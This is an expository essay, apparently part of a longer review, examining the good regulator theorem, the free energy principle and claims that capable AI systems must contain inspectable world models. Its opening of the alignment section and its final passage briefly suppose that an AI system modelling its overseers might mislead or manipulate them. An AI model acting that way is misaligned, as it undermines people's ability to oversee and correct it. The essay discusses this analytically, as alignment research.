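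Conceding that a thermostat contains a model does not damage their conclusion, since the argument fails at its second step whether or not the first is true. But they then have to explain what kind of model would matter for consciousness. They answer that the model must belong to a living, self-maintaining organisation with a stake in its own survival, which is a much more controversial claim than the point about necessary and sufficient conditions. If they had questioned the first step, they could have rejected the argument without deciding which models matter.

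Pivovarov (2026), in *TEVSER*, builds a theory of consciousness on the theorem. He too cites Conant and Ashby with the wording "must contain", and he calls their result a central theoretical basis of his framework, which he means to apply to artificial systems as well as organisms. He writes that each regulator in a living system has a model of the part it regulates. He calls the complete set of these models the system's self-representation, Ω, and describes a series of levels through which it develops. The regulators work independently at Ω⁰ and influence one another at Ω¹. An inner world of experience appears at Ω² and self-consciousness at Ω¹⁰.

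Pivovarov insists that Ω exists "within the system itself" and is not a description imposed by an observer. The 1970 theorem cannot establish this, because it guarantees only a mapping that an observer could write down after watching the regulator. Pivovarov does not claim that every regulator has experiences. He introduces them only at Ω², where the system has a shared internal space of differentiated signals. The theorem does not support that step either, so he has to defend it on other grounds, and he does propose tests that link his levels to brain organisation and behaviour.

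Wilterson and Graziano ask whether their ball-catching agent is conscious and answer "yes and no". The agent has a simple version of the information that, on their theory, leads people to believe they have subjective experience. They write that one could call it conscious in that sense, in a simple form, though it has no complex thought and cannot report anything. They say they want to take the mystery out of consciousness rather than make grand claims for a small network. Their answer depends entirely on attention schema theory. The good regulator theorem gives no separate reason to call the agent conscious, so a reader who rejects attention schema theory will see only a program with a grid that shows where its spotlight is.

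### Evidence from the control of movement

Neuroscientists have good reason to think the brain contains models even without the theorem. The body schema is a well-documented case, because the motor system uses it and damage to it impairs movement as expected.

Graziano and Webb explain how the brain uses the body schema to control the arm. To reach for a cup, the motor system needs to know the hand's starting position. If the schema has that position wrong, the motor system chooses muscle forces suited to the wrong position, and the hand misses. For example, if the hand is 20 cm to the left of the cup but the brain places it 25 cm to the left, the brain will plan a 25 cm movement and the hand will overshoot by 5 cm. Experimenters can create such mismatches, and the resulting errors show that the motor system relies on the brain's estimate.

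Although a faulty sensor might cause the same error, the body schema is more than a reading from the arm. The brain builds it from sight and bodily sensation, and it can outlast the arm. Wilterson and Graziano note that some people who have lost an arm still have a representation of it, which they experience as a phantom limb. The schema can also grow. Graziano and Webb give the example of women who wore feathered hats and came to avoid knocking the feathers, as if the hat had become part of the body.

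Evidence also comes from cases of damage. People struggle to move an arm accurately, or even hold it still, when it is numb and hidden from view. Graziano and Webb report similar problems after damage to the superior parietal lobule, an area towards the top and back of the brain that researchers think is essential for computing the body schema. Damage to a corresponding area in monkeys has similar effects.

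This evidence and Conant and Ashby's proof do not depend on each other. The evidence also supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that human brains use a model to control the arm, not that every good controller of an arm must. Graziano and Webb themselves describe another method, in which the controller tries different muscle forces and repeats the ones that succeed.

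## The free energy principle: organisms as models of their environment

The free energy principle makes a much broader claim than the evidence about arm movements can support. According to the principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston of University College London has developed with many co-authors, one can describe the inside of anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as inferring the state of the outside, under certain conditions. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have used the principle to argue that neurons, bacteria and plants perform this kind of inference. It also reports that the yearly number of papers about the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017 and again by 2020.

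Friston has compared his result with Conant and Ashby's theorem. But he reached it by another route, and he means something different by "model".

### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of a state is −log p, where p is the state's probability, as in Zhuravlev's cosmology. Suppose a badger in its sett can feel whether the air in the entrance tunnel is cold or mild, but can't see whether there is snow outside. Over many winters, the four combinations occur with these probabilities:

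| | Cold air | Mild air |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| No snow | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The air is cold a quarter of the time and mild the rest, so cold air has a surprise of 2 bits and mild air 0.42 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.81 bits, which is the entropy of the tunnel air. Average surprise equals entropy whenever the long-run frequencies of states match their probabilities. This is the free energy principle's closest link to Conant and Ashby, who also measured success by entropy.

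When the air is cold, the probability of snow is 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. To calculate this, the badger would need to know the whole table. Suppose instead that it makes a guess q, which assigns a probability to each external state y. If b is the state it senses, the variational free energy is

F = −log p(b) + D[q(y) ‖ p(y|b)].

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise. If the badger feels cold air and thinks snow is as likely as not, its free energy is 2.32 bits. If it raises the probability of snow to 0.8, free energy falls to 2 bits, the lowest value possible while the air is cold. To reduce it further, the badger has to act to make the tunnel milder. In active inference, an organism both improves its guesses and acts to change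 what it senses.

Statisticians call a table like the badger's a generative model, because it gives joint probabilities for hidden causes and the sensations they produce. They usually write such a model down and compute with it. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2021) explains that in the free energy principle, the generative model is the steady-state density, the long-run probability of each combination of states. The badger need not store the table, because the table only describes how often things happen in and around its sett.

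### Markov blankets

To apply the principle, one must separate the inside of a system from the outside. Friston does this with a Markov blanket, a term from the study of networks of probabilities. A set of states b is a Markov blanket between internal states x and external states y if

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

Once the blanket state is known, the internal states provide no further information about the external states, and vice versa. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which the internal states do not influence directly, and active states, which the external states do not influence directly.

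Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, gives the example of a cell. Its surface provides the sensory states of its Markov blanket, and the internal scaffolding just beneath provides the active states. He writes that a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern almost at once. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, go further and claim that every living system has one.

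The usual argument for the principle had been that a system that did not minimise free energy would disperse and cease to exist. Friston found this somewhat tautological and reversed it in 2013, arguing that any system with a Markov blanket and stable long-run frequencies will appear to minimise free energy.

Friston starts from the random disturbances that keep pushing a system away from its usual states. If the share of time the system spends in each state is stable over the long run, its average motion must carry it back towards the usual ones. The same is true of the internal and active states, which move towards combinations that are common given the external states, even though nothing outside the blanket influences them directly. He writes that they behave "as if they know where they are in the space of external states". He then treats the internal states as encoding beliefs about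 the external ones, and concludes that the system will appear to perform Bayesian inference, that is, to update probabilities correctly in the light of evidence.

Friston calls this a heuristic proof. He supports it by simulating a primordial soup of subsystems that interact only at short range and looking for lifelike organisation in it.

### How Friston uses the good regulator theorem

Friston mentions Conant and Ashby's result only after completing this derivation. He writes that his conclusion, together with its Bayesian interpretation, is "exactly consistent with the good regulator theorem", which he summarises as "every good regulator is a model of its environment". He presents the theorem as an earlier result that agrees with his own and does not use it as a premise. Whether his derivation is valid therefore does not depend on the theorem or its 1970 proof.

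Friston's summary also differs from the 1970 title, which says that a regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Friston instead says that it must be a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby made the same change when they applied their theorem to the brain.

Ruffini gives the theorem a larger role, writing that it "underpins" predictive theories of the brain such as the free energy principle. This may be a fair account of where the idea came from. Virgo and colleagues also see Conant and Ashby's influence in some work on the principle, including a long treatment that Friston circulated in 2019. But the claim is wrong if it means that the principle depends logically on the theorem, at least for the derivation that Friston and colleagues set out in 2021. That derivation starts from a Markov blanket and a steady state, and neither assumption comes from the 1970 theorem.

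### The synchronisation map

More recent versions of the principle derive a model from averages. At steady state, individual states keep changing but the probability of each stays the same. Each blanket state has a corresponding average internal state and average external state. If no two blanket states share the same average internal state, that average identifies the blanket state, which in turn determines the average external state. The resulting map from average internal state to average external state is called the synchronisation map.

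Suppose the blanket state is a number b, the external states average b and the internal states average 2b. An internal average of 4 means that b is 2, so the external average is also 2. If b rises to 3, the averages become 6 and 3. The synchronisation map is therefore

σ(m) = m/2,

where m is the internal average. An observer can treat an internal average of 4 as a belief that the external state is probably somewhere near 2.

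Aguilera and colleagues derive the general rule for linear systems with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. If each kind of state is a single number with a long-run mean of zero, the external average equals the internal average multiplied by C(y,b)/C(x,b). C(y,b) is the covariance of the external and blanket states, which measures how much they vary together, and C(x,b) is the covariance of the internal and blanket states. In the example, this ratio is ½.

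A synchronisation map may not exist. If the internal average is the same for every blanket state, it carries no information about the outside. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) therefore assumes a synchronisation map under stated conditions before deriving anything about how such systems behave over time.

Friston and colleagues use a mercury thermometer as an example. The air temperature is the external state, and the height of the column is the internal state. The temperature and volume of the mercury make up the blanket. Any temperature and volume of the mercury has an expected height, which corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures. One can therefore describe the thermometer as responding to heat or as inferring the temperature of the air.

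This example shows how much the principle differs from the 1970 theorem. A thermometer regulates nothing, yet under the free energy principle it counts as a model of the air. The lever stuck at r1 was an optimal regulator and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a model, but its state never varies, so no synchronisation map could recover a changing environment from it. Neither result implies the other, so "exactly consistent" can only mean that they do not conflict.

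In a more elaborate illustration, Friston and colleagues simulated a collection of large molecules. Each had a chaotic electrochemical state and moved under forces that depended on its neighbours. They identified a group of internal molecules and a blanket around it. They then found the combinations of internal electrochemical states and external movements that were most strongly correlated. By fitting a curve to these, they could estimate the external movements from the internal states.

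The correspondence is real, but Friston and colleagues found it by searching for the strongest correlation, and such a search is likely to find something among many interacting variables. The simulation therefore shows that an observer can infer what is happening outside from the state of the inside. Testing whether the inner molecules depend on this correspondence to hold together would require disturbing it and seeing whether they drift apart.

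### The premises compared

| | Conant and Ashby's theorem | Free energy principle |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Entropy of the outcome | Surprise of the system's own states |
| Condition | Exact minimum, with no needless randomness | Steady state with a Markov blanket |
| Access to the outside | Full | Only through the blanket |
| Mapping | From system states to actions | From average internal to average external states |

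The quantities look alike because average surprise is entropy, but they have different roles. Conant and Ashby compare all possible regulators and pick those that leave the least entropy. In the free energy principle, surprise is relative to how the system itself usually behaves, so even a system that behaves very erratically can satisfy the principle.

Suppose one school hall is always at 19, 20 or 21 °C, with equal probability, while another is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 5 to 35. The entropies of their temperatures are 1.58 and 4.95 bits, so Conant and Ashby would call the first hall better regulated. Both halls are at steady state, and if both have Markov blankets, the free energy principle applies equally to each, so it has no counterpart to the word "good" in "good regulator".

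An engineer can introduce a goal by choosing the steady state, which Friston and colleagues describe as the practical use of the principle. The engineer writes down a generative model in which the desired states are the probable ones, then builds a system that lowers free energy under that model. The system contains a model only because the engineer put one in, as in model predictive control.

The free energy principle treats access to the environment more realistically than the good regulator theorem does. In Friston's account, internal states have no direct access to external states, just as a brain has access to the world only through its senses.

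However, the Markov blanket also limits what information the internal states can carry about the outside. Suppose the badger remembers seeing snow fall last night, but the tunnel air is mild this morning. The badger's memory carries information about the ground outside that the tunnel air does not, so the internal and external states are not independent given the air, and the air is not a Markov blanket. Including more states in the blanket could restore it. But wherever a blanket does hold, the internal states can't add anything to what the blanket's present state already reveals about the outside, and much of what people expect a model of the world to do is remember what is out of sight.

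The two mappings also run in opposite directions. Conant and Ashby's mapping goes from the system to the regulator and may send every state to the same action. The synchronisation map goes from the inside to the outside, so the internal average must determine the external one. This requirement is stronger and closer to the ordinary meaning of "model". But the map holds only for averages, and it gives the current external average without predicting what will happen next.

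### Being a model and having a model

The distinction Virgo and colleagues draw between being a model and having one comes from a 2018 paper by Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris. A system has a model only if it has states that encode beliefs, but it can be a model just by corresponding to its surroundings in some way. The wax impression of a key is a model of the key in this second sense, though it has no beliefs. Conant and Ashby's proof is also about being a model.

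The free energy principle involves both ideas, which are easy to confuse. Its generative model is the set of long-run probabilities for the organism and its surroundings together. An organism "is" this model only in the sense that it lives in a way that produces those probabilities. The beliefs encoded by its average internal states sound more like a model that the organism has. But Friston says that internal states "appear" to have solved the problem of inference, and Friston and colleagues say that one can "construe" a thing as performing inference. In both cases the beliefs come from an observer's description.

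Virgo and colleagues face the same difficulty with their own theorem, in which an observer also attributes the beliefs to the agent. They say their agent "has a model" but accept that, in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, one could say it "is a model" instead. The same applies to the free energy principle. To show that an organism has a model in a stronger sense, researchers need evidence like that for the body schema.

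### Problems with the 2013 derivation

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai checked the argument of *Life as we know it* step by step. Martin Biehl is also one of Virgo's co-authors.

Biehl and colleagues found two different definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. One requires that internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket, and the other requires that they be statistically independent once the blanket state is known. The first does not guarantee the second, as they show with a counterexample that has one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. The external and internal variables never influence each other directly, but they have a correlation of about 0.15 for any fixed blanket state.

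The correlation arises because influences take time to travel around the loop. An internal state may have affected the outside through an action a moment ago. The active state has since changed, but the inside and the outside are both still affected by what happened.

Biehl and colleagues object mainly to Friston's claim that the internal states always determine a set of beliefs for which the system's motion lowers free energy, and that these beliefs match the correct probabilities. They constructed systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but for which no such beliefs exist. They also found systems where suitable beliefs exist but can be arbitrarily far from the correct probabilities.

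Friston and colleagues reply that some of the observations are correct but that none defeats the principle. They agree that neither definition of a blanket implies the other. They explain that the principle applies only where so few of the states influence one another directly that both definitions hold, a condition the early papers had not made explicit. They also acknowledge that the 2013 paper omitted the important point that the beliefs depend on average internal states, not on the internal states at any given moment.

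They answer that the size of the difference between the beliefs and the correct probabilities does not matter as long as it is the same everywhere. Adding a constant to free energy does not change its slopes, so the system moves in the same way. They concede that nothing guarantees a constant difference.

This reply defends the description of how the system moves, but not the claim that it models its environment well. Suppose free energy exceeds surprise by 10 bits everywhere. The system then moves exactly as it would if its beliefs were perfect, although the beliefs an observer attributes to it are badly wrong. As an alternative, Friston and colleagues suggest defining the beliefs as the correct probabilities. Free energy then equals surprise, but only because the observer has chosen beliefs that make them equal.

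Biehl and colleagues regard the version based on averages as a different proposal, to which their counterexamples do not apply. But they doubt it shows that the internal states encode anything. The average internal state depends entirely on the blanket, so the blanket itself might just as well encode the beliefs.

The earlier linear example illustrates this doubt. Suppose b has a variance of 1, and the internal and external states each scatter independently around their averages, also with a variance of 1. Guessing the external state without any observations gives an error variance of 2. Seeing the actual internal state can reduce this to 1.2, and seeing the blanket can reduce it to 1. The internal state carries information about the outside, but never more than the blanket does.

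Friston and colleagues accept that the inference appears only on average, and compare this to how neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain's response to the same stimulus. Averaging helps a researcher find a regular pattern in noisy recordings. But a badger deciding whether to go out has only its present internal state, not the average over all the mornings with the same tunnel air.

### How many systems meet the conditions

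Aguilera and colleagues asked how often the principle's assumptions hold in the simplest systems that could satisfy them. They studied linear systems with random noise and weak connections, for which they could calculate the answers exactly or approximate them closely.

The motion of such a system at steady state has two parts. One carries the system towards more probable states and counters the noise. The other, called solenoidal flow, circulates among equally probable states. Friston compares the combined motion to climbing a mountain by a winding path. The derivation requires that solenoidal flow not link certain groups of states, such as external and active states.

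Aguilera and colleagues found that both this condition and the Markov blanket hold only in a narrow range of cases. In the version they examined most closely, removing the unwanted circulation requires symmetrical connections, so that any two neighbouring groups influence each other in the same way. They consider this very unusual for living things, which act on their surroundings quite differently from how they take in energy and matter. They think the conditions would probably hold even less often in nonlinear systems, though they have not proved it.

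These results are hard to reconcile with the claim by Kirchhoff and colleagues that every living system has a Markov blanket. A cell has a membrane, but this physical barrier does not guarantee statistical independence.

The synchronisation map does much better on this test. Aguilera and colleagues found that many linear systems have one, because it does not depend on a Markov blanket. In the example, suppose that the external state tends to be above its average whenever the internal state is. The blanket condition then fails, but the averages are still 2b and b, so the map is still m/2. Because synchronisation maps are common, finding one is little evidence that a system is an organism.

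Aguilera and colleagues' other main result is that two quantities are not generally the same, though some papers on the principle appear to treat them as if they were. The first is how fast the external state changes on average, over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state. The second is how fast the most likely external state changes as the blanket changes over time.

A tide gauge illustrates the difference. Suppose a harbour master notes how fast the water is rising each time the gauge reads two metres. The tide is coming in on half of those occasions and going out on the other half, so the average is zero. A captain needs the reading from ten minutes ago to tell whether the water is rising. Averaging over every occasion with the same blanket state similarly discards the system's history.

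In the weakly connected systems without unwanted circulation, the average flow of the external state is zero to a first approximation, even though the most likely external state keeps changing. Aguilera and colleagues found only one case where the average flow matches the change in the most likely state, a system with no noise where the agent observes its environment without affecting it. They compare the weaker version of the principle, which covers only averages, to the statement that a population of animals tends to maximise its fitness, which is of very little use for predicting what one animal will do next.

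Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, reply that these results are correct but do not undermine the principle. They attribute the confusion between the two averages to unfortunate notation in an earlier paper and say that the principle has never required the averages to be equal. They also object that Aguilera and colleagues expected that free energy would describe the motion of external states, which the principle does not cover.

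They support the second point with two fields of arrows on a flat surface. In the first, every arrow points to the centre. The second turns each of those arrows by a quarter turn, so that they run in circles. A simple linear rule relates the two fields, and both are at rest in the centre. But a particle that follows the first field approaches the centre, while one that follows the second circles it forever. A mathematical link between two flows therefore does not imply that they look alike.

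The same example is a reason for caution about the synchronisation map, which is also a mathematical link between what happens inside and what happens outside. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel themselves write that the free energy principle does not settle whether systems really minimise free energy "or whether we can merely describe them as such". If they are right, the principle can't settle whether an organism really has a model either, because the organism's beliefs are part of the same description.

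Many neuroscientists use active inference without relying on this derivation. They assume that a person or animal minimises free energy under a particular generative model, then test how well that assumption explains its behaviour. Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms do not apply to such work. Aguilera and colleagues agree that it does not depend entirely on the principle's mathematics, but think it owes much of its "intellectual and rhetorical support" to the principle. A model of how people choose between two levers would predict their choices equally well without that support, and its success would be evidence about those people but not about everything that has a boundary.

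## Alignment: the claim that capable AI systems must have world models

Researchers in AI alignment have a practical reason to ask whether a model is inside a system or only in an observer's description. If a capable AI system held a model of the world, people might be able to read it and learn what the system expects its actions to achieve. A system with a model of its supervisors might also work out how to mislead them. The good regulator theorem seems to guarantee that such models exist, by an argument that runs like this:

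1. A capable AI system steers outcomes reliably, so it is a good regulator.
2. Every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.
3. The AI system therefore contains a model of the world.
4. People can therefore find that model and inspect it. In a more worrying version, the model will include the people who oversee the system.

Writers tend to state one or two of these steps and leave the rest to the reader. Much of the criticism comes from Wentworth's 2021 post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood's 2024 explainer, and the comments on both.

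### Whether a capable system is a good regulator

People call an AI system capable when it achieves goals, but Conant and Ashby rate a regulator by how predictable it makes the outcome. A reader of Wentworth's post illustrates the difference with a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that fights the rubbish will succeed on some days and fail on others. One that does nothing leaves the streets dirty every day, so the outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and the regulator is optimal by their measure. Another reader defends the paper on the grounds that a "good" regulator keeps an outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed this maximises anything people want. This defence is fair to the paper, but it undermines the alignment argument because it means a system can be capable without being a good regulator.

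Wentworth answers that one can recast pursuing goals as reducing entropy. He gives every outcome a utility, a number measuring how good it is, and shifts the numbers so that none is above zero. He then attaches coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes, so that a utility of −2 adds two flips, and therefore 2 bits of entropy. A regulator that minimises total entropy should then also maximise average utility.

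Maximizing expected utility does not always minimize entropy. Suppose one regulator always gets a utility of −1.5, and another gets 0 half the time and −2 the other half. The second has a higher average utility, −1, but it leaves 2 bits of entropy (1 on average from the flips and 1 from uncertainty about which outcome occurs), while the first leaves 1.5. Another reader worked out a correction in which an outcome's utility depends partly on how probable the regulator makes it. Wentworth also concedes that the 1970 proof does not work with his construction.

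AI systems also rely heavily on feedback. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. This is error control, which Conant and Ashby set aside. Harwood's readers argued about whether the theorem can cover it. One objected that a room thermostat senses the temperature it controls, not the weather, and that every control system works this way. Harwood suggested dividing time into short steps, so that each reading influences the next action. The objector replied that a thermostat works continuously. He cited a precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature and whose manual gave no sign of a model. Someone else answered that the theorem concerns optimal controllers, and that controllers of this common type are often not optimal.

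Dividing time into steps suits a computer program better than a thermostat. But the state at each step must then include whatever the agent has just observed, and the theorem implies only that the best action can depend on that observation. Wentworth remarks that the theorem is trivial in feedback control.

Feedback can even replace a model. Another of Harwood's readers imagined a heating controller that calculates the indoor temperature from conditions outside instead of measuring it. The objector replied that the controller would need to account for how well the walls conduct heat, how many people and pets were in the room and how warm the adjoining rooms were, and that this would only save the cost of a thermometer. An AI system that can check its results often may likewise manage with a poor model of its surroundings.

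### From being a model to containing one

Wentworth writes that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He considers the title's claim "simply false" if "model" has its usual meaning of a reconstruction of a system's variables or structure from some information about them. He finds Conant and Ashby's notion of a model "rather silly", because a regulator that received the state of an enormously complex system and passed it on unchanged would count as a model of it.

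Harwood set out to explain the proof rather than attack it, and he reaches a similar verdict. He treats any two outcomes as a small lottery inside a larger one. If λ is the probability that one of the two occurs, then

H(Z) = λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y) + g(λ),

where Z′ is the small lottery, Y covers all the other outcomes, and g(λ) is the entropy of whether the small lottery takes place at all. Making the likelier of the two outcomes likelier still, at the other's expense, changes only H(Z′), which falls as the lottery becomes more lopsided. The lemma follows without any calculus, and nothing in the argument resembles the making of a model. Harwood thinks it not very useful to read the theorem as a result about models. If one were being very generous, he writes, one might call the theorem's condition necessary but not sufficient for modelling. Even that is too generous, given the school caretaker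 who ran an accurate simulation and still tossed a coin between two settings.

*A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani 2024) extends the complaint to that principle, a result from control theory. People sometimes cite both the principle and the good regulator theorem as proof that an agent needs an internal model to have an optimal policy. Thobani argues that both results rely on definitions so permissive that they apply to systems that use no internal model, so neither is even evidence that such models are necessary. He thinks a model has to make predictions that represent variables in its target, which the definitions don't require.

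Wentworth tries to repair the result in stages. He first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state itself. Suppose the caretaker has no thermometer but can work out the temperature exactly from the frost on the window and the ice on the pond. If different combinations of frost and ice imply the same temperature, the simplest optimal caretaker chooses the same boiler setting for all of them. If the observation leaves the temperature uncertain, his choice depends only on the probabilities of the different temperatures given what he has seen.

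Wentworth shows this for a regulator that maximises average utility, which can choose its best response to each observation separately. He was not sure it also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, where the best response to one observation depends on the responses to all the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has since offered a proof for a regulator that minimises entropy with imperfect knowledge. But a regulator can act as if it had estimated the temperature without containing an estimate.

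Wentworth gets a model inside the regulator by revealing the goal only after the observation. The regulator observes X, stores something about it in a memory M, and later receives a second input Y that determines which task it must perform. Suppose an evening caretaker studies the barometer and the sky and leaves a note for a colleague, who will learn only in the morning whether the school is holding a sports day, a picnic or an exam. The note has to be useful for every plan, because the colleague can't go back and look at the evening sky. Wentworth assumes that the regulator makes the best possible decisions and stores no more information than it needs for them. He also assumes that if two observations imply different probabilities for the system's state S, the best decision differs in at least one possible task. He proves that M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′). If all that matters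 is whether it rains, the note must therefore give the chance of rain and leave out the barometer reading.

One reader of the post concluded that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks "will build, remember, and use internal models of their environments", but admitted that the training data may not be varied enough to make every difference matter. Wentworth called the summary basically correct, but said applying the theorem to a particular network would take careful setup. The reader also wanted a published version that others could cite in arguments about agency and about how AI systems model humans.

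The argument depends heavily on the variety of tasks. If the school only ever plans a sports day, which it should cancel when the chance of rain exceeds 40%, the note need only contain the instruction "cancel" or "go ahead", without a forecast. A network trained on a narrow range of tasks may store similar instructions. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee the best possible decisions or the smallest possible memory.

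Another reader suggested that an agent seeking power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals, would have to model the world to judge how much power an action would bring. Wentworth replied that he would expect exactly that sort of theorem. *Convergence Towards World-Models* starts from the same comparison with power-seeking. This kind of argument doesn't need the 1970 theorem, because it derives the need for a model from the range of goals, whereas Conant and Ashby derived it from good regulation.

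### How recent work uses the theorem

The theorem has a minor role in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a paper on AI governance by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026). They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, which they say requires, among other things, a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that the decision-maker in this loop must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. The model must capture whatever matters for control, which may include social structures and changes over time.

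Chin and colleagues say that sensing gives only a partial impression of the environment, whereas the proof assumes a complete one. Their description of a decision as a mapping from sensed inputs to interventions is much closer to what Conant and Ashby proved. Their example of a simple control system, the thermostat, works without a model of how the room will change. But they also give their own reason for wanting a model, which is that a decision can set off feedback that reinforces an unwanted result. That reason applies equally to an AI system, a company and a government, and the framework would lose little if they dropped the citation.

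*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites the 1970 title as the "classical statement" of the idea that a competent agent must have learned about its environment, but it does not rely on the theorem and turns instead to newer results. The paper examines what an agent must keep in memory when it has only its own experience to go on and isn't told which environment or task it faces. This setting is much closer to that of Wentworth's caretakers than to Conant and Ashby's table of probabilities.

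*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?* treats the person testing an AI system, rather than the system itself, as the regulator. The evaluator wants the system to pass when it has some desired property and fail when it does not. The post argues that as AI systems take on more complex work, the tests must include more elaborate models, at first of software environments and eventually of the AI system itself. A test for honesty, for example, depends on assumptions about how the system stores beliefs and acts on them.

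This is a sensible worry about testing, but entropy is the wrong measure for it. An evaluator that passed every system would leave 0 bits of entropy. Redefining the outcome as whether the verdict is correct does not solve the problem, since an evaluator that was always wrong would also leave 0 bits. A commenter on the post doubts that the theorem bears on the validity of tests. He recommends measuring simple things and checking them thoroughly, for instance by seeing whether the result holds when the prompt and setting change.

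The post *distilling the internal model principle* applies the control theorists' result to a very capable AI system whose workings nobody understands. It requires a model's states to change in step with its target's states, and different target states to have different counterparts in the model. The second condition rules out the device with a single state, which satisfied the weaker definition for any environment. However, it also means that a model needs at least as many states as its target. A robot could meet this condition for one moving object it is chasing, but no AI system could meet it for the whole world in full detail.

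### Two accounts of a world model

Two papers from 2025 interpret the theorem very differently. In one, *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) build on the theorem, writing that every good regulator "must contain a good approximation of that system". They consider regulation good if the system stays within a stable range, and say that closed-loop feedback keeps it there. They describe the states of the regulator and the system as matching one to one, and propose that such a regulator could give an AI system a compressed representation of its whole environment.

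The 1970 proof supports none of these additions. The proposal also seems inconsistent, because a one-to-one mapping keeps every state distinct, so it cannot compress anything. Any compression has to happen earlier, when someone decides which details of the world to count as states.

Alicea and colleagues offer Daisyworld as one candidate for a world model of this kind. On this imaginary planet, devised by James Lovelock, black and white daisies steady the temperature by absorbing or reflecting sunlight. It is a good example of regulation by feedback, but no daisy stores a description of the planet or predicts its weather. Alicea and colleagues do acknowledge that a system that sends information in unpredictable bursts, like avalanches on a sandpile, challenges the idea of a tight match between regulator and system.

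Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take inspiration from Conant and Ashby's idea of defining a model by a structure-preserving mapping, but judge that the theorem relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings" and does not seem immediately useful for neural networks. They also refuse to infer a world model from good performance. They give the example of a program that predicts the next board in noughts and crosses, without error, by looking up the sequence of moves so far in a table. They see no point in saying that this program has a model of the game.

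By their definition, a network contains a world model if some simple function g, applied to its internal activations, gives a simplified state of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the world W is the living room, a camera turns it into input data X, and a network turns the data into activations and then into motor commands. The simplified state could be the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could work out the position itself, even if the network had not. Researchers usually choose a linear function, known as a linear probe, and train it to predict the position from the activations.

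Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read the same information directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other in text already roughly encode relationships such as that between countries and their capitals, so finding those relationships inside a network that receives the counts shows little about what the network has done. Researchers can also alter a representation to see whether the output changes. If they shifted the vacuum cleaner's internal record of its position a metre to the left, it should steer as if it were there.

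The definition requires a world model only to represent the current state, not to simulate the results of actions. A network could therefore pass every test and still be unable to plan. Alicea and colleagues require much more of a world model, including prediction, but they give no comparable procedure for finding one in a trained network.

### Finding the model and reading it

People can inspect a world model only if they can locate it inside the AI system, and the 1970 theorem doesn't show that there is anything there to locate. Its mapping h runs from the states of the world to the system's actions and skips everything in between. The noughts-and-crosses program could have exactly the same mapping as a second program that keeps track of the board. An inspector would find a representation of the board in the second program but only a long list in the first. The theorem applies equally to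 both, so it can't be used to predict which kind of program an inspector will find.

Wentworth's repair comes closer, because M is a memory inside the regulator and must carry specific information. But it leaves open how the regulator encodes that information. The evening caretaker could write "otter" for a 30% chance of rain and "heron" for 40%, as long as his colleague knew the code. Ten possible forecasts can be paired with ten code words in 3,628,800 ways, and any of these satisfies the theorem. An inspector might work out such a small code by comparing many notes with the weather that followed. A network's memory can hold vastly more combinations, and reading it is feasible only if the code has some regular pattern, such as the linear one that probes look for. Wentworth said in the comments that he was already working on a more promising question, which was when a regulator's model mirrors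 the structure of its system as well as its outward behaviour.

Inspection therefore depends on experiments. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found a concise mapping from a network's activations to the positions on an Othello board. They also discuss a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, though later work has questioned that neuron's role in the predictions. These findings show that some networks contain readable representations of some things, but not that every capable system must contain them. A researcher who finds no representation can't conclude that none exists, because the encoding may be too complicated for the probe to detect.

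### Whether the model includes the overseers

The idea that an AI system must model its overseers has a precedent in an argument about people. One of Wentworth's readers recalls that the psychologist Chris Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger cited the theorem in an account of self-punishment. They argued that a person who tries to avoid punishment is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and must therefore internalise a model of society's preferences, which then regulates the person. The reader found some form of this plausible but doubted that the theorem's mathematics had much to do with it. The same reasoning suggests that an AI system will model the people who train and monitor it.

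A commenter on Harwood's post points out that the conclusion depends on what the AI system regulates. It might regulate only its own outputs, to keep them in line with human goals. But once it acts in the world, it also regulates things that affect people, and in effect the people themselves. He thinks this greatly raises the risk of manipulation, especially if the designers have not noticed the change.

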